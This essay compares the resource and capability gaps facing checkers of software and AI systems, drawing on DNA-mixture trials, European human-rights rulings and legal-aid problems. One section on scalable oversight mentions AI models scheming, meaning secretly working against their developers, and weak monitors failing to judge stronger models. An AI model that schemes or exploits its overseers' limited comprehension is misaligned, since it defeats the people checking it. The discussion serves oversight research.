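# Equality of arms between those who deploy AI systems and those who check them

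## What is equality of arms, and what does the checker of an AI system lack?

Equality of arms is the fair-trial principle that each party must have a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The problem it addresses arises in and out of court, wherever a deployer (a party that uses an AI system or other software, or relies on its output) faces a checker (anyone who tests or contests that system). A checker may be a defendant, a defence expert, a regulator or an outside evaluator of AI models. Checkers usually have less money, expertise, computing power and information than deployers.

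John Wakefield's murder trial is a good example. *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), Chief Judge DiFiore's opinion for New York's highest court, recounts that a man was strangled in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord in April 2010. Police took samples from his shirt collar, his forearm and the cord, which contained mixtures of several people's DNA. The State Police laboratory, using its usual method, calculated that about 1 unrelated person in 1,088 would fit the mixture on the back of the collar. The data then went to Cybergenetics, a company whose program, TrueAllele, does probabilistic genotyping, which uses statistics to assess whether a person's DNA is present in a mixed, degraded or very small sample. The program calculated a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the same piece of collar, meaning that the DNA evidence was that many times more probable if Wakefield had contributed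 to the mixture than if an unrelated black person had.

Wakefield's lawyers asked for the source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. Cybergenetics held it as a trade secret, the prosecutors did not have it, and the trial court refused the request. The defence did have some 1,500 pages of documents, and a free trial of the software was available for checking known samples. But at the hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method, the defence called no expert and offered no evidence. The conviction stood. Judge Rivera, who agreed with DiFiore only on the result, thought it wrong to admit the TrueAllele figures before independent experts had examined the code, but found the rest of the evidence overwhelming. Wakefield's own trial expert agreed that his DNA was on the collar and the cord. So a fairer contest would probably not have changed the verdict.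 It is less clear how a defendant in Wakefield's position would discover an error if the program had made one.

### What the principle requires

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a non-binding summary of case law, defines equality of arms as a reasonable opportunity for each party to present its case "under conditions that do not place him at a disadvantage" relative to the opponent. Many of the Court's judgments add the word "substantial", and its decisions reflect this. The Court rejected a defendant's complaint that the prosecutor stood on a raised platform, because the platform did not harm the defence. But it found a violation where a defence lawyer had to wait fifteen hours and then plead in the early hours of the morning.

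The European Court of Human Rights sometimes considers equality of arms together with the related right to an adversarial hearing, which is the right to know and comment on all the evidence and submissions meant to influence the court. Equality of arms compares the positions of the two sides, but a hearing can fail to be adversarial even when both are treated alike, as when a judge relies on a document that neither has seen. The parties can also be unequal when the hearing is adversarial, and this is the case that matters for software. A defendant can receive every page of a technical report and be free to answer it, yet have nobody who can understand it. The Court has accepted that it may be hard to challenge an expert's report without another expert in the field, but how far European or American courts will go to make up for a party's lack of resources is a separate question.

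### What the checker is short of

The resource gap is the checker's shortage, compared with the deployer, of access to the system, test data, expertise, money, time, computing power or knowledge of past faults. Several of the clearest examples come from the New Jersey murder case against Paul Caneiro, in which two laboratories used STRmix, the other leading DNA mixture program in the United States. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's brief, *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), gives the defence's account. The brief was unsuccessful, as Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, found STRmix reliable and admitted the evidence.

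Access can be partial. Two defence experts in Caneiro's case read STRmix source code but could not run it one instruction at a time and watch what it did, so neither saw the program work on the samples in the case. Defendants may also want access for their own purposes. Criminal Legal News reports that Lydell Grant, convicted in Texas partly on DNA evidence that could not exclude him, was released on bail after TrueAllele excluded him and a database search led to another man, who confessed.

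Checkers also lack test data, though this is less obvious. Measuring how often a DNA program makes mistakes requires DNA mixtures from known contributors. A police laboratory can make these mixtures, and New York's made some with up to four contributors. A defendant usually has only the samples from the case, whose contributors are in dispute.

Few people have the expertise to review this kind of software. According to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, one computer scientist, Nathan Adams, did most or all of the four or five outside code reviews that supporters of STRmix often cite. Adams then turned down paid work on a newer version, because he thought the restrictions made a meaningful review impossible and did not want his name on another partial one. The office's brief puts the cost of properly verifying and validating a piece of software at up to half the budget for building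 it, which is more than any public defender can spend on one client.

A checker can run short of time because the deployer or developer limits it, or because there is too much to check. The legal scholar Roth writes in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that defendants may run TrueAllele themselves, but only for a limited period and without the source code. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models are not capable of scheming (secretly working against their developers), warns that AI systems can produce more output than people can realistically review. Checking also takes computing power. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, testified that the number of calculations in a case can depend on the time and computer resources allotted to it, and that harder mixtures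 take longer. A checker who wants to rerun a difficult sample under different assumptions therefore needs enough time and computing power to do so.

Finally, the checker lacks knowledge of past faults. Adams testified that he cannot discuss what he saw in earlier STRmix reviews because of threatened lawsuits and protective orders (court orders that let a party see confidential material under set conditions). Perlin's team made no effort to preserve old versions of TrueAllele, so a checker who learns of a fault today may be unable to test the version used to secure an old conviction.

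The deployer is not always at fault when a program goes untested. Lemieux remarked that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential but that none of them had completed one. The defence answered that the conditions made one impossible. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an account from the developer's side, describes a federal appeal in which the defence had the TrueAllele method, a computer to run it on, and case and validation data, but tested nothing. That may have been a tactic, or the defence may have had nobody who could design the tests. As Roth says, access does not guarantee that defendants will understand what they receive. A list of what a deployer offered is therefore a poor measure of what a checker could do with it.

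### Why the deployer's advantage grows

A defence lawyer may encounter a given program only once in a career, while the developer, and often the prosecutor's office, deals with it repeatedly. Cybergenetics keeps a public list of disputes over its source code, with downloadable copies of rulings and its own motions. The list includes refusals of access by trial courts in Ohio, New York and Pennsylvania. Each refusal makes the next one easier to justify, because courts can cite it in later cases. When DiFiore held that Wakefield had not needed the code for the hearing, the opinion cited decisions from Pennsylvania, California and Nebraska in support, while noting that a New Jersey appeal court had ruled the other way in the Pickett case. Confidentiality terms like those that bind Adams stop the defence side from building up knowledge in the same way.

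The developer also has a large influence on which tests are run and who sees them. At the time of Wakefield's hearing, TrueAllele had been through about 25 validation studies, which test a method on samples whose true answers are known. Perlin took part in most of them, and Judge Rivera pointed out that he took part in all nine that went into evidence. In a declaration to another court, Cybergenetics counted more than 35 studies, of which eight had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. That doesn't show that the unpublished studies went badly, and Perlin testified that most validation studies in forensic science are internal and stay unpublished. DiFiore also gave weight to four studies that laboratories had done independently. But a defendant can't respond to a study that was never published, and can't easily pay for a new one if the study they need hasn't been done.

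Trade secrecy makes this worse. Perlin had published the general mathematics behind TrueAllele but kept the detailed engineering private, so a critic could study the theory without knowing whether the program implemented it correctly. New York's disclosure rules at the time did not cover the code because prosecutors did not hold it either. Developers have a real commercial interest in secrecy. Prison Legal News reports that in one Pennsylvania case, Cybergenetics and the state warned that disclosure could harm the company financially. Roth argues that licensing fees and civil lawsuits can still protect a developer's property, and that secrecy should not block a defendant's access to code that is material to a criminal case.

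Cybercheck is an AI tool that is supposed to place suspects at crime scenes. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* describes a murder trial in which prosecutors had no direct evidence tying the defendant, a man named Black, to the scene. The Cybercheck witness testified that the tool put Black's phone within a few feet of the scene with more than 90% accuracy, and jurors later said that they would not have convicted him without that evidence. A WIRED investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that in several high-profile cases Cybercheck's evidence was either demonstrably wrong or impossible to verify by other means. Prosecutors eventually dropped it from several murder cases.

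### Testing from outside and from inside

Black-box testing means giving a system inputs and studying its outputs, without seeing how it works inside. With a DNA program, a checker might enter mixtures with known contributors, or rerun the sample from the case with one assumption changed. Roth compares rerunning the sample this way to asking a human expert a hypothetical question. White-box access means access to the internals, which are the source code for ordinary software, and the weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activity for an AI model.

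Perlin argued that nobody needs the source code to validate a program, since what matters is whether the whole system gives reliable results. This argument has considerable merit, because a test on known samples can catch a mistake anywhere in the system, including places where no reader of the code would have looked. But it covers only the kinds of sample that somebody tries. Roth also identifies a limit that more testing of the usual kind will not remove. Such tests can show how often a program wrongly includes a person, but not whether a reported likelihood ratio is ten times too high, because no true ratio exists to compare it with.

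White-box access is useful because it lets a checker look for flaws in the code. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told a federal court to expect about six flaws in every 1,000 lines of code. TrueAllele has 170,000 lines, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), so their average implies roughly 1,000 flaws. The average does not show how many of those would alter a result, and perhaps very few would. Heimdahl, testifying later for Caneiro, called access to the code an absolute necessity but said it did not guarantee that a reviewer could declare the code good.

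### When the system is more able than its checker

Money, time or a court order could in principle supply everything that Wakefield and Caneiro lacked. AI researchers also have to deal with the possibility that the checker is less capable than the system. Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise more capable AI systems. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI models, while in 2022 Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

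Some methods give the weaker overseer more computing power. Others set capable systems against each other, as in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes both approaches and cautions that they might not scale to superhuman systems. It also warns that nobody has verified that AI systems used as overseers are themselves aligned. The field has made progress in limited settings, but as of October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

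The 2016 definition is largely about a resource gap, while the 2022 definition is about a capability gap, a difference in ability between a judge and the AI system it must judge that more money or access may not remove. The two are easiest to confuse when the checker lacks expertise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides the capacity for oversight into the ability to understand a process, for instance through expertise, and the resources to control it, such as labour and monitoring tools. A public defender who cannot read code could, with enough money, hire somebody like Adams. Hiring doesn't help if no human expert can follow what an AI system has done. With TrueAllele, the gap in expertise is mostly the kind that hiring can close, because specialists can understand its method and examine its code, even though it does calculations that no analyst could do by hand.

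The line is not sharp, since extra time and computing power can make a weak judge somewhat better. This seems to have a limit. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites experiments in which weaker language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap between them grew too large. Both gaps can also appear in a single system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists both the volume of AI output and narrow superhuman abilities that reduce a reviewer's comprehension. A company could deal with the volume by hiring more reviewers, but they might understand the work no better than the existing ones.

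## Does the right to a fair trial include equal resources?

European and American courts agree that a fair trial does not require equal resources, but that the poorer side must get enough help to present its case. Most disputes are about how much help is enough and what a party must show to get it. One of the closest European parallels to checking an AI system is a case that followed the collapse of an Icelandic bank, in which the prosecutors had a search tool that the defence could not use.

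### A search tool for one side

Kaupþing, one of Iceland's largest banks, failed in October 2008. Shortly before, it had announced that a company belonging to a member of Qatar's royal family had bought about 5% of its shares. Investigators found that Kaupþing itself had lent the whole purchase price. Icelandic courts convicted the bank's chairman, its chief executive, the head of its Luxembourg subsidiary and a major shareholder, and sentenced them to between four and five and a half years in prison. The four men complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which had to decide in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) whether the defence should have had access to more of the prosecutors' data.

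The Icelandic government divided that data into three layers: everything the special prosecutor had seized, the documents investigators picked out as relevant, and the evidence submitted in court. Investigators used a program called Clearwell to get from the first layer to the second. They entered keywords, put the matching documents into three folders, then searched those folders again and read them by hand. The matching documents, known as the "tagged" data, still belonged to the first layer, but the Court considered them separately.

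| Material | What it held | What the defence could see |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | Everything the prosecutors seized, including an estimated 20 million emails | The defendants' own emails and recorded phone calls |
| Tagged documents (part of the full collection) | About 776,000 documents from the keyword searches | No list, and no searches of its own |
| Investigation documents | What investigators judged relevant | A list, and access to the documents |
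| Evidence in the case | About 6,300 pages | Copies, with transcripts in place of video recordings |

In March 2013 the defence asked for a list of everything the police had acquired but not submitted in court. Failing that, it wanted a list of the tagged documents, or at least of those that matched 15 search terms. The trial court refused because no such lists existed and the prosecutors had no duty to create them. The government later told the Court that a list of the emails alone would run to about 400,000 pages, and that the data was likely to include private information about other people.

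The Court accepted that prosecutors with a vast amount of unread material may sift it, but said that letting the defence help define what counts as relevant would be an important safeguard. This matters because prosecutors who believe that a loan was improper will choose keywords that turn up signs of that, and an email that helps the defence may contain none of them. However, the four men had not named any issue that further searches of the full collection could clarify, and the Court was reluctant to allow a "fishing expedition". It added that the prosecutors did not know what was in the full collection either, so to that extent they had no advantage.

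The Court was more critical about the tagged documents. Investigators had reviewed these and decided what to leave out, without involving the defence and without a judge's supervision. Further searches would have been "technically rather straightforward", and the Court did not think privacy was an insurmountable obstacle. If prosecutors refused to let the defence have such searches carried out, this would in principle raise an issue under the right to adequate facilities for preparing a defence.

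Even so, six of the seven judges found no violation on this point. (All seven found a violation on another, because the son of one of the Icelandic Supreme Court judges had been a senior employee of the bank.) Their main reason was that the men had often complained to the prosecutors but had never formally asked a court for access to the full collection or proposed a new search with their own keywords, though Icelandic law allowed both. The court evidence also included rough overviews of what the prosecutors had seized, and the men had still not said what kind of evidence they wanted. The Court concluded that the trial as a whole was fair.

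Judge Pavli dissented. He compared asking the defence to be specific about millions of documents to asking for the exact position of a needle in a haystack. He thought the defence's searches would have been no more of a fishing expedition than the prosecutors' own, and that the majority had skipped the usual test of whether a restriction on the defence is strictly necessary. He also found it far-fetched to say that the prosecutors had no advantage, since even when the defence has good access, prosecutors have normally had longer with the material, have more people to analyse it and know it better. Drawing on American practice, he argued that in cases with this much data the defence should by default be able to run its own searches, with tools comparable to the prosecutors' and a judge supervising from an early stage.

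Pavli's point about specifics is hard to answer. The defence had proposed 15 search terms, though in a request for a list rather than a search, and losing on that distinction seems harsh. But the majority's reasoning still helps later defendants, because anyone who formally proposes keywords for a search like this and is refused can now cite the Court's own statement that such a refusal would raise an issue.

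### A much richer opponent

Giving the other side a search tool costs much less than giving it a legal team. The European Court of Human Rights considered the cost of lawyers in *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005). McDonald's had sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet that attacked its food, its advertising to children, its treatment of animals and its record as an employer. Steel was a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week, and Morris was a single parent with no wage. Legal aid did not cover libel, and the pair had to prove the leaflet's statements true because English law presumed them false.

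The trial took 313 days in court, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. The British government cited an estimate that McDonald's spent more than £10 million on the case, while Steel and Morris appear to have raised at least £40,000. They lacked the money to trace expert witnesses or even to make photocopies. They proved some of the leaflet's claims, but the English courts ordered Steel to pay £36,000 in damages and Morris £40,000.

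The Court said that a state does not have to use public money to ensure "total equality of arms", as long as neither side is at a substantial disadvantage. Whether fairness requires legal aid depends on what is at stake, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the person can argue the case alone. The Court had rejected a similar complaint in 2002 from a journalist named McVicar. He had to prove one main allegation at a trial of just over two weeks, and had a specialist solicitor before the trial and on appeal.

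Volunteer lawyers drafted Steel and Morris's first pleadings and appeared at a handful of hearings, and the trial judge gave the pair a lot of latitude, even rewording their questions to witnesses. The Court held that this was no substitute for "competent and sustained representation" by an experienced lawyer who knew the case, and found a violation. The unfairness came from a very large gap in legal help combined with an exceptionally demanding case, not from McDonald's budget as such.

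The British state, not McDonald's, had the duty to put this right. The Court also noted that states can choose how to do so, for instance by simplifying the procedure instead of paying for lawyers. Simpler procedures could be useful in technical disputes, because they make checking cheaper for everyone and nobody has to decide how much public money the weaker side deserves.

### When the other side has the expert

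The European Court of Human Rights does not give parties a general right to a second expert, even though it can be hard to challenge an expert's report without one. A national court may refuse a request for another report if it has good reason to think it unnecessary. A refusal is harder to justify when the first expert is close to the prosecution. In Jordan Stoimenov's case against what is now North Macedonia, the Ministry of the Interior started the proceedings with a criminal complaint. The European Court records his objection that the national courts had convicted him partly on an expert opinion from the same ministry's forensic bureau. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2009)139* (2009), which closed the case, explains that the trial breached equality of arms because the courts had dismissed his repeated requests for an alternative report.

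In disputes like this, the Court considers the expert's position in the proceedings, how the expert carried out the work and how the judges treated the opinion. According to a summary of the case law on legalblog.ie, a medical report in a field the judges don't know is likely to dominate their view of the facts, so the parties must be able to comment on it effectively. A likelihood ratio from a program like TrueAllele is at least as far outside most judges' knowledge as a medical report.

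A party's claim to a second expert is therefore strongest where the first expert is tied to the other side and that expert's opinion largely decides the case. The claim is much weaker where a neutral expert has reported and the party hopes for a more favourable opinion. Vague requests are also likely to fail. In *Einarsson*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a separate complaint about two Qatari witnesses because the defence had never properly explained what their evidence would add.

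### Publicly funded experts in the United States

American constitutional law gives some poor defendants an expert at public expense. Oklahoma charged Glen Burton Ake with murdering a couple and shooting their two children. His only defence was insanity, and he could not afford a psychiatrist. State psychiatrists had assessed his fitness to stand trial, but nobody had assessed his sanity at the time of the killings. The jury convicted him and sentenced him to death. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that when a defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial, the state must provide access to a competent psychiatrist to examine the defendant and help evaluate, prepare and present the defence.

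The Court reached this result by weighing the defendant's interest, the state's interest, and how far an expert would reduce the risk of error. The defendant had an obvious and very strong interest in an accurate verdict, while the state had little competing interest except cost. The Court reasoned that a state, unlike a private litigant, cannot legitimately want to keep an advantage that makes the verdict less accurate. But it limited the right to one psychiatrist, and gave the defendant no right to choose the psychiatrist or to receive money to hire one. A state must supply the "basic tools" of a defence, which may be much less than a wealthier defendant could buy.

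The Court did not settle how far this reaches beyond psychiatry. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the ruling covered only death penalty cases, though most courts have since applied it more widely. The Michigan Supreme Court did so in *People of Michigan v. Johnny Ray Kennedy* (2018), a murder case involving a mixture of DNA from the victim and three men. Kennedy's lawyer asked for an expert to help him understand the DNA evidence. The trial judge refused, and told him to talk to the expert, read up and go to a conference. An appeal court upheld the refusal, partly because the defence had not raised any specific concern about the evidence.

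The Michigan Supreme Court recognized a problem with that reasoning. If defendants must prove in detail how an expert would help, they need to know what the expert would say before they can have one. The court sent the case back with a more lenient test, under which a defendant must show a reasonable probability that an expert would help and that the trial would be fundamentally unfair without one. The lawyer must still learn enough about the science to explain to the judge why the expert is needed. The US Supreme Court had already said in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985) that "undeveloped assertions" were not enough, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on that limit in 2024.

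Lisa Bergman's case had a worse outcome for the defence. After a crash that killed two young men, prosecutors had toxicology results showing alcohol and prescription drugs in her blood. Her lawyer told the judge that he knew no chemistry and could not say what the numbers meant. The judge wanted a clearer account of what an expert would do but never got one, and the trial went ahead without a defence expert. Another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, let the conviction stand in 2022 because the Supreme Court had clearly established a right only to mental health experts, according to Temple Law School's *The “Unclear” Right to Expert Assistance*. The ruling is narrow, because federal courts can overturn a state conviction in this kind of review only where Supreme Court precedent is clear. But it means a state court can refuse a toxicologist or a DNA expert with little risk that a federal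 court will correct it.

State courts have also disagreed about DNA experts. An archived training page from the National Institute of Justice quotes one court as holding that a poor defendant facing DNA evidence must have access to such an expert. According to Justia's summary of *State v. White*, a Connecticut court upheld a refusal to pay for one.

Courts have also left open whether the expert must work for the defence. In the US Supreme Court's *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017), an Alabama defendant had been examined, but no expert had helped his lawyer understand the results or use them at sentencing. The lawyer had told the judge that looking at the records himself would be no use. Five justices held that an examination alone fell well short of what *Ake* required. They did not decide whether a neutral expert, available to both sides, could be enough. Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters,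 thought *Ake* could be read to allow one. The difference would matter to someone contesting software, because a neutral expert can report on whether a program generally works, but a defence lawyer also needs somebody to suggest questions that might expose an error in the particular case.

### Finding an expert in England and Wales

A right to an expert does little to help a defendant if no expert will take the work. The UK has many expert witnesses. Hilborne (2026), in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK*, reports that about 7,500 of the 31,000 do the work regularly and that many make a decent living from it. But people who will analyse phones and other digital evidence for defendants on legal aid are harder to find.

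Computer Weekly's *Unequal access* reports that police forces have their own digital forensic units, while most defendants depend on legal aid to pay for an expert. The Legal Aid Agency pays £83 an hour for analysing where a phone was at a given time, but analysts charge £200 to £300 or more for commercial and civil work. Angus Marshall, a digital expert and university lecturer, gave up defence cases about two years before the article. They brought in about £25,000 a year, and the accreditation his insurers demanded would have cost between £10,000 and £30,000, plus the cost of a quality manager. At £83 an hour, an expert would have to work between about 120 and 360 hours to pay for the accreditation alone.

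The lack of a second expert can affect verdicts. Prosecution experts used signal data from Jodie Rana's phone to argue that she had been at the scene of an arson, and a court convicted her in 2015. Her conviction was overturned after another expert showed that she could have been much farther away. Tim Forte, a defence barrister, told Computer Weekly that when the defence cannot find an expert, the trial is delayed or goes ahead without one.

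Some of Computer Weekly's other figures are less direct evidence of a shortage of experts. The Bar Council estimates that legal aid spending per person fell by 39.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2024, but that figure covers all legal aid. The magazine also counted 4,264 times between 2020 and 2024 when courts rescheduled a trial because late disclosure had left the defence unprepared. The problem there was mainly a shortage of time, because even a well-paid expert could not have reported on evidence that had not arrived.

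A House of Lords committee reached a similar view of the expert shortage in February 2026. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the committee found the community of defence experts underfunded, fragmented, small and uneven in quality, and paid less than prosecution experts. It called on the Ministry of Justice to review legal aid rates. In a transcript of one of the committee's hearings, published by UK Parliament, a questioner said several witnesses had described how hard it was to get the Legal Aid Agency to approve payment for an expert at all. Doughty Street Chambers' *Growing risk of miscarriages of justice*, by a barrister who gave evidence, adds that defence experts often face delays and practical obstacles in getting access to the material, which increases their workload and costs and makes them harder to hire.

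The Ministry of Justice told Computer Weekly that it was appointing a national forensic science lead to raise standards and improve efficiency. Its statement did not mention legal aid rates.

### Equal procedure and a minimum of help

The law in these cases gives both sides the same procedural rights, including the right to call evidence and answer the other side's. It also provides a minimum of help, so a party who could not otherwise take part may get a lawyer or one competent expert. Neither side has to match the other's spending. In practice, a defendant may get less than this minimum, because they may be allowed to instruct an expert only at a rate that few experts will accept.

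The best argument for guaranteeing only a minimum is that equal resources have no natural limit. To match McDonald's, British taxpayers would have had to find about another £10 million for one libel case, and the company could then have spent more. Public money is finite, and a state that spends without limit on one defendant has less for the others. A defendant also does not need to repeat the whole investigation, because raising a reasonable doubt is enough. The Icelandic government added that equality of arms does not entitle the defence to the same powers as the police, since those powers reach into the private lives of people who are not on trial.

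The argument for going further is that it would make verdicts more accurate, and much of that argument is already in *Ake*. If a state has no legitimate interest in an advantage that makes verdicts less reliable, it is hard to see why the help should stop at one expert when the evidence is too complicated for one expert to check. A fixed minimum also works badly when a party must say what it expects to find before it can have the means to look for it, as the bankers in Iceland and the lawyers for Kennedy and Bergman had to. The party with the fewest resources is the least able to do that.

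This argument is much stronger for some resources than for others. It does not justify giving every defendant the prosecution's budget. But when the stronger side already has a search tool, a set of test samples or spare computing time, sharing it may cost very little, in which case the worry about unlimited spending hardly applies. Pavli's proposal, for example, would have let the defence search the same data with comparable tools under a judge's supervision, without requiring Iceland to pay for a second investigation.

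## How does DNA mixture software reach its number, and what could be wrong with it?

Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix work out which combinations of people's DNA could have produced a mixed sample, and how well each combination explains the laboratory's measurements. They then compare an explanation that includes the suspect with one that does not. These programs clearly improve on the methods they replaced. But the result depends on choices by the developer, the laboratory and the analyst, and when the sample is poor, changing one setting can turn support for the prosecution into support for the defence.

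### What the laboratory measures

A forensic DNA profile covers a tiny part of a person's DNA. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a 2024 review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that laboratories now usually examine 20 to 24 locations, or loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats itself. The number of repeats varies between people. Analysts call each version an allele and name it by its number of repeats. Everybody has two copies of each locus, one from each parent, so a person's genotype at one locus might be 12,14, or 12,12 if both parents passed on the same allele.

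The laboratory makes millions of copies of these stretches, sorts them by length and produces a chart with a peak for each allele. A taller peak generally means more DNA. One person normally produces no more than two real peaks at a locus, so three or more at several loci point to a mixture. The chart does not show which alleles came from the same person. If two people left peaks at 12, 14, 15 and 17, their pairs could be 12,14 and 15,17; 12,15 and 14,17; or 12,17 and 14,15.

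Copying the DNA also distorts the results. Stutter is a small false peak, usually one repeat shorter than a real allele, so a low peak at 13 beside a tall one at 14 could be stutter or another person's DNA. Drop-out occurs when a contributor's allele fails to appear, usually because the sample held too little DNA. Drop-in occurs when an allele appears that came from none of the contributors. These problems are worst when the sample is only a few cells, such as those a person leaves by touching an object.

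Analysts used to resolve these ambiguities largely by judgement, often with poor results. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described several examples in its 2016 report on forensic science in criminal courts. In one, the original experts in a gang rape case knew that another suspect had implicated a man, and said that the DNA evidence could not exclude him. Dror and Hampikian showed the same evidence to 17 other examiners without telling them about the case. Only one agreed with the original experts, and 12 excluded the man.

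### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

An analyst first decides what data to give the program. The chart always contains some background noise, so most laboratories set an analytical threshold, perhaps 50 relative fluorescence units (RFU), and ignore any peak below that height. TrueAllele instead takes in peaks as low as 10 RFU and models the noise.

The analyst then usually enters an assumed number of contributors. Five real alleles at one locus require at least three people, but people often share alleles, so a four-person mixture can look like a three-person one. Newer versions of STRmix can allow for two consecutive numbers, such as three and four, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review of current methods.

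The next part is the model, a set of equations that predict the peak heights for any given set of genotypes and amounts of DNA. Suppose that in the two-person example the peaks at 12 and 14 are about 1,000 RFU tall and those at 15 and 17 about 200. One person with 12,14 who left a lot of DNA and another with 15,17 who left a little would easily explain these heights. If the pairs were 12,15 and 14,17, each person would have one peak five times as tall as the other, which is unlikely with a reasonable amount of DNA. The model also allows for stutter, drop-out, drop-in and the decay of old DNA, and some of its settings come from the laboratory's own tests. Older statistics did not use peak heights, which is probably partly why the State Police figure in Wakefield's case was so much less striking than TrueAllele's.

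There are far too many possible combinations to check by hand, so STRmix explores them using a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a guess about each contributor's genotype and how much DNA each person left, makes a random change, and calculates how probable the measured peaks would be under the new guess. It generally keeps a change that explains the peaks better, but sometimes keeps a worse one so that it doesn't settle too early on a guess when better ones exist. After very many steps, the combinations that explain the peaks well have come up most often, and STRmix weights each combination by how often it came up. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same data rarely give exactly the same result.

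Finally, the program calculates a likelihood ratio at each locus by dividing the probability of the peaks if the suspect and unknown people contributed by their probability if only unknown people did. For the unknown people, it uses a population database to account for how common each genotype is. It then multiplies the ratios from all the loci together, which is how the numbers become so large. If a good sample from one person shows alleles A and B, and each makes up 10% of the copies in the population, the ratio at that locus for a suspect with A,B is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 50. Ten such loci give 50^10, or about 98 quadrillion.

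The likelihood ratio depends on which alternative the analyst chooses, and it is not the probability that the suspect contributed. In a textbook example from Butler and colleagues with just two loci, the ratio was above 1,000 when the alternative contributor was an unrelated person, but only 8 when it was the suspect's brother. For this reason, they write that experts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that no sample has a single true ratio.

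### One locus, worked by hand

Suppose a sample comes from one person and shows only allele A at one locus. A makes up 10% of the copies in the population. The suspect has A and B, so if he left the sample, his B must have dropped out. Assume each copy drops out independently with probability d, and ignore drop-in.

If the suspect is the source, seeing only A requires his A to appear, which has probability 1 − d, and his B not to appear, which has probability d. The probability of both is therefore d(1 − d).

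If the source is an unrelated person, they may have two copies of A, as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the population does, and A will then appear unless both copies drop out. The only other possibility is that they have one A and a different allele, as 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the population does, and the other allele must then drop out, just as the suspect's B would have to.

| | If d = 0.2 | If d = 0.01 |
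|---|---|---|
| Suspect: d(1 − d) | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Unrelated person with two As: 0.01 × (1 − d²) | 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0096 | 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999 |
| Unrelated person with one A: 0.18 × d(1 − d) | 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.0288 | 0.18 × 0.0099 = 0.001782 |
| Unrelated person, total | 0.0384 | 0.011781 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.16 ÷ 0.0384 ≈ 4.2 | 0.0099 ÷ 0.011781 ≈ 0.84 |

When drop-out is common, the missing B is unremarkable and the suspect's A counts against him, but when it is rare, the missing B is hard to explain and somebody with two As fits better. The ratio rises above 1 once d exceeds about 0.012. The effect compounds across loci. Five loci like this one would give a ratio of about 1,260 with d at 0.2, but about 0.42 with d at 0.01, which slightly favours the suspect.

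The value of d depends mostly on how much DNA the sample contains. The heights of the peaks that did appear are good evidence of that amount, so an analyst cannot honestly choose any value they like. But d also depends on the threshold, since a higher threshold means that more real alleles count as missing. A defendant who receives only the final ratio cannot tell how much it would change under other reasonable settings.

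### A wrong model, wrong code or wrong use

The model itself may be wrong. The worked example assumes the same drop-out rate for every allele, but in badly decayed DNA the longer alleles drop out more often. A program that ignored this would misjudge how likely an allele was to be missing, even if its code had no errors.

The software may also implement a good model incorrectly. If a programmer typed 1 − d instead of 1 − d² in the worked example, the ratio would change from 4.2 to 4.3 when d is 0.2. Nobody would notice the error from the output. PCAST wanted separate evidence that a method was valid and that the software carried it out correctly.

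Even a sound program can give a bad answer. The analyst may enter the wrong number of contributors, set an unsuitable threshold, compare the wrong explanations, or use the program on a worse sample than any it has passed tests on. Butler and colleagues describe a proficiency test with a four-person mixture in which some alleles had dropped out. The participants used several programs and assumed between three and five contributors. Their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to about 10²⁸. Some of this spread is legitimate, because the participants did not all compare the same explanations, but seven results wrongly favoured excluding someone who had contributed.

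The main checks differ in what they can find:

| Check | Wrong model | Wrong code | Wrong use in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation study | Can reveal it, for the kinds of sample tested | Can reveal it if the error noticeably changes those results | Cannot reveal it directly, but can show that the case sample is outside the tested range |
| Rerunning the case sample | Shows which adjustable assumptions matter, but not which are right | Usually repeats the error | Can reveal it when the checker changes the settings |
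| Reading the code | Shows what the program assumes, but not whether DNA behaves that way | Can reveal it directly | Cannot reveal it without the case records |

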